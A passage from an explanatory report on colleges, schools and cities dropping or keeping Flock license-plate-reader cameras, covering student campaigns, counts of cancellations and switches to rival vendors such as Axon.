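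The contract partly supported Flock's position. Flock rents out its cameras and still owns them, so a customer can't simply take them down, and the college's term hadn't ended. Elgin could also presumably have blocked every outside agency's access and left the cameras running.

But that would have done little to reassure students, who can't see a camera's settings as they drive past. If the college did offer to pay in full, Flock probably had little to lose by removing six cameras a few months early.

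Other customers have been able to leave before their contracts ended. The Institute for Justice (2026) lists local governments that have dropped plate readers, including Midland, Texas, which gave Flock 60 days' notice, and Manvel, Texas, which gave 30. Elgin's contract may have lacked an early-termination clause, or Flock may have read it differently. A district that wants to be able to get rid of its cameras should ask for a removal deadline, because offering to pay the full price may not be enough.

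Covering the cameras has since become fairly common. In September and October 2026, at least seven local governments on the institute's list covered theirs or decided to.

### The campaign on other campuses

Students have led much of the opposition at colleges, while residents and civil-liberties groups have led it at schools. One likely reason is that most college students are adults and many drive their own cars past the cameras every day.

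Emory University removed a dozen plate readers from its Atlanta campus in September 2026 and declined to renew its contract with Flock. Inside Higher Ed covered the news as part of a wider student campaign, and Slashdot's *College Students are Pushing Colleges to 'De-Flock'* (2026) quotes its report. In July 2026, The Bulwark described a campaign at 75 colleges and universities.

In Illinois, students and educators are asking college leaders to end their contracts with Flock. They say the cameras violate students' privacy and endanger immigrant students, as well as student activists whom the Trump administration has targeted. The concern about activists applies much more to colleges than to elementary schools. A camera at a campus entrance can show whose cars arrived on the morning of a protest, but not who took part.

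The Illinois campaign can also cite documents obtained by Torin Monahan, a surveillance researcher, and the Chicago radio station WBEZ. They show that police and federal agents searched records from several public campuses dozens of times in 2025 in connection with immigration enforcement. The campuses included Joliet Junior College and the University of Illinois campuses in Chicago and Urbana-Champaign. According to Philip, federal immigration authorities had direct access to a college's data in some cases.

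Joliet has seven Flock cameras, and students have to pass at least one to get to class at the main campus, but they can't tell by looking at a camera who runs it or who can search its records. Lui Rodriguez, a student there, was shocked to learn that the college had a contract with Flock.

Other universities, such as Syracuse, have stood by their cameras. Universities can also cite investigations of more serious crimes than most school districts can. These include the homicide near Ohio State and the shooting at Brown, which killed two students and injured nine other people, according to NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*.

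### How many cities have left?

Far more cities than schools have publicly dropped the cameras. The Institute for Justice counted 284 local governments that had canceled or declined to renew contracts for plate readers between the start of 2025 and October 22, 2026. Nearly a third of them did so in September and the first three weeks of October. The institute wants courts to require warrants for searches of plate-reader records, so it has an interest in a high number, but its rules are fairly strict. It leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another company. (It does seem to have counted the city of Newburgh, New York, twice.)

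In August, NPR gave a much lower figure of about 100 cities, from the DeFlock campaign's database. The database also includes cities that turned down a deal or only deactivated their cameras, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how fast cities were leaving.

Even 284 is less than 6 percent of Flock's customers, since the company has contracts with more than 5,000 states, cities, towns and counties, according to Signal Cleveland. Before cancellations surged in September, Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, told NPR that the company would add seven times as many customers in 2026 as it lost. He was counting customers rather than cameras, so gaining a village with two cameras would make up for losing a city with 200.

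Many of the 284 gave reasons that would apply equally to a school. Arvada, Colorado, cited public trust. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". Hutto, Texas, objected that other agencies could search its records without following its police department's rules.

Other governments stopped using the cameras mainly because their state had acted. Plano, Texas, disabled its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding the technology, and two Florida cities canceled after the state banned the cameras from its rights of way. Cancellations can also lead to more cancellations. Richmond, Virginia, decided not to renew partly because the system was "less useful" after other local governments had stopped using it.

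Some of this is happening close to the Texas schools whose search logs The 74 examined. Manvel, which lies largely within the Alvin school district, voted unanimously in September to stop funding its plate readers, though that doesn't affect the school district's own eight cameras. In nearby League City, residents voted against the cameras by a fairly close 25,436 to 21,673, or 54 to 46 percent. A public vote is better evidence of what people want than the comments at a council meeting, which the angriest residents are the most likely to attend.

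Elsewhere in Texas, the Dallas city council rejected a proposal to stop funding 300 Flock cameras, despite public opposition (Brown, 2026, *Dallas City Council rejects proposal to end Flock camera funding*). The school district in Baldwinsville, New York, also defended its cameras that fall.

### Do those who leave buy from a rival?

Some cities that left Flock still have plate readers because they bought them from another company. The Los Angeles police, who are among Flock's largest government customers, declined in July to renew right away because of concerns about privacy and civil rights. But the city already had agreements to get plate-reader data from Axon and Motorola, according to Fortune (2026).

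Other places have made different choices:

| Place | What it did about Flock's rivals | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | Signed a one-year deal with Axon | NPR |
| Longmont, Colorado | Signed with a competitor | NPR |
| Pasco County, Florida | Is replacing Flock's readers with Axon's | Signal Cleveland |
| Benton County, Washington | Replaced Flock's readers with Axon's | Signal Cleveland |
| Englewood, Colorado | Rejected a proposal to switch to Axon | Institute for Justice |
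| Albany, California | Voted against Motorola's readers | Institute for Justice |
| Princeton, Texas | Dropped both Flock and Motorola | Institute for Justice |
| El Paso, Texas | Barred any new cameras without the council's approval | Institute for Justice |

Nobody seems to know how common switching is. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, told investors that "a significant number of agencies" wanted to move to his company and credited its privacy controls. Axon wouldn't tell NPR how much business it had gained.

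Switching to Axon may not solve the problem people complained about. Denver residents had worried about sharing records for immigration enforcement, yet Axon has several multimillion-dollar contracts with the Department of Homeland Security for products that include body cameras and Tasers. Langley said the city's choice puzzled him. He is not neutral, but Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who opposes Flock, makes a similar point. "You're just replacing one color of camera for another," he told NPR.

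Guariglia thinks Flock has attracted more anger than its rivals partly because people who know what its cameras look like notice them everywhere. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, worries more about systems that combine plate readers with tools such as facial recognition, drones and gunshot detectors. These systems have drawn almost no large protests. A district that replaced its Flock cameras with a broader security package from another company could therefore collect more information about students and face fewer complaints.

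There is no sign yet that Cleveland's schools, Worthington, Olentangy, Emory or Elgin have bought another company's plate readers, though some of these decisions are only weeks or months old. Schools need a replacement less than police do. Police want a network that can follow a car across a region, while a school mostly wants to know who was in its parking lot, which an ordinary security camera can often show. In Clark County, the police's announcement was only about Flock, so they could still consider a rival.

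Cleveland was looking for a new supplier in the fall of 2026 and took proposals until September 8. Its safety director had warned that six months wouldn't be long enough to vet one. Council member Michael Polensek supported the July extension because he didn't want the plate readers to "go dark", but he told Signal Cleveland that he would not support another.
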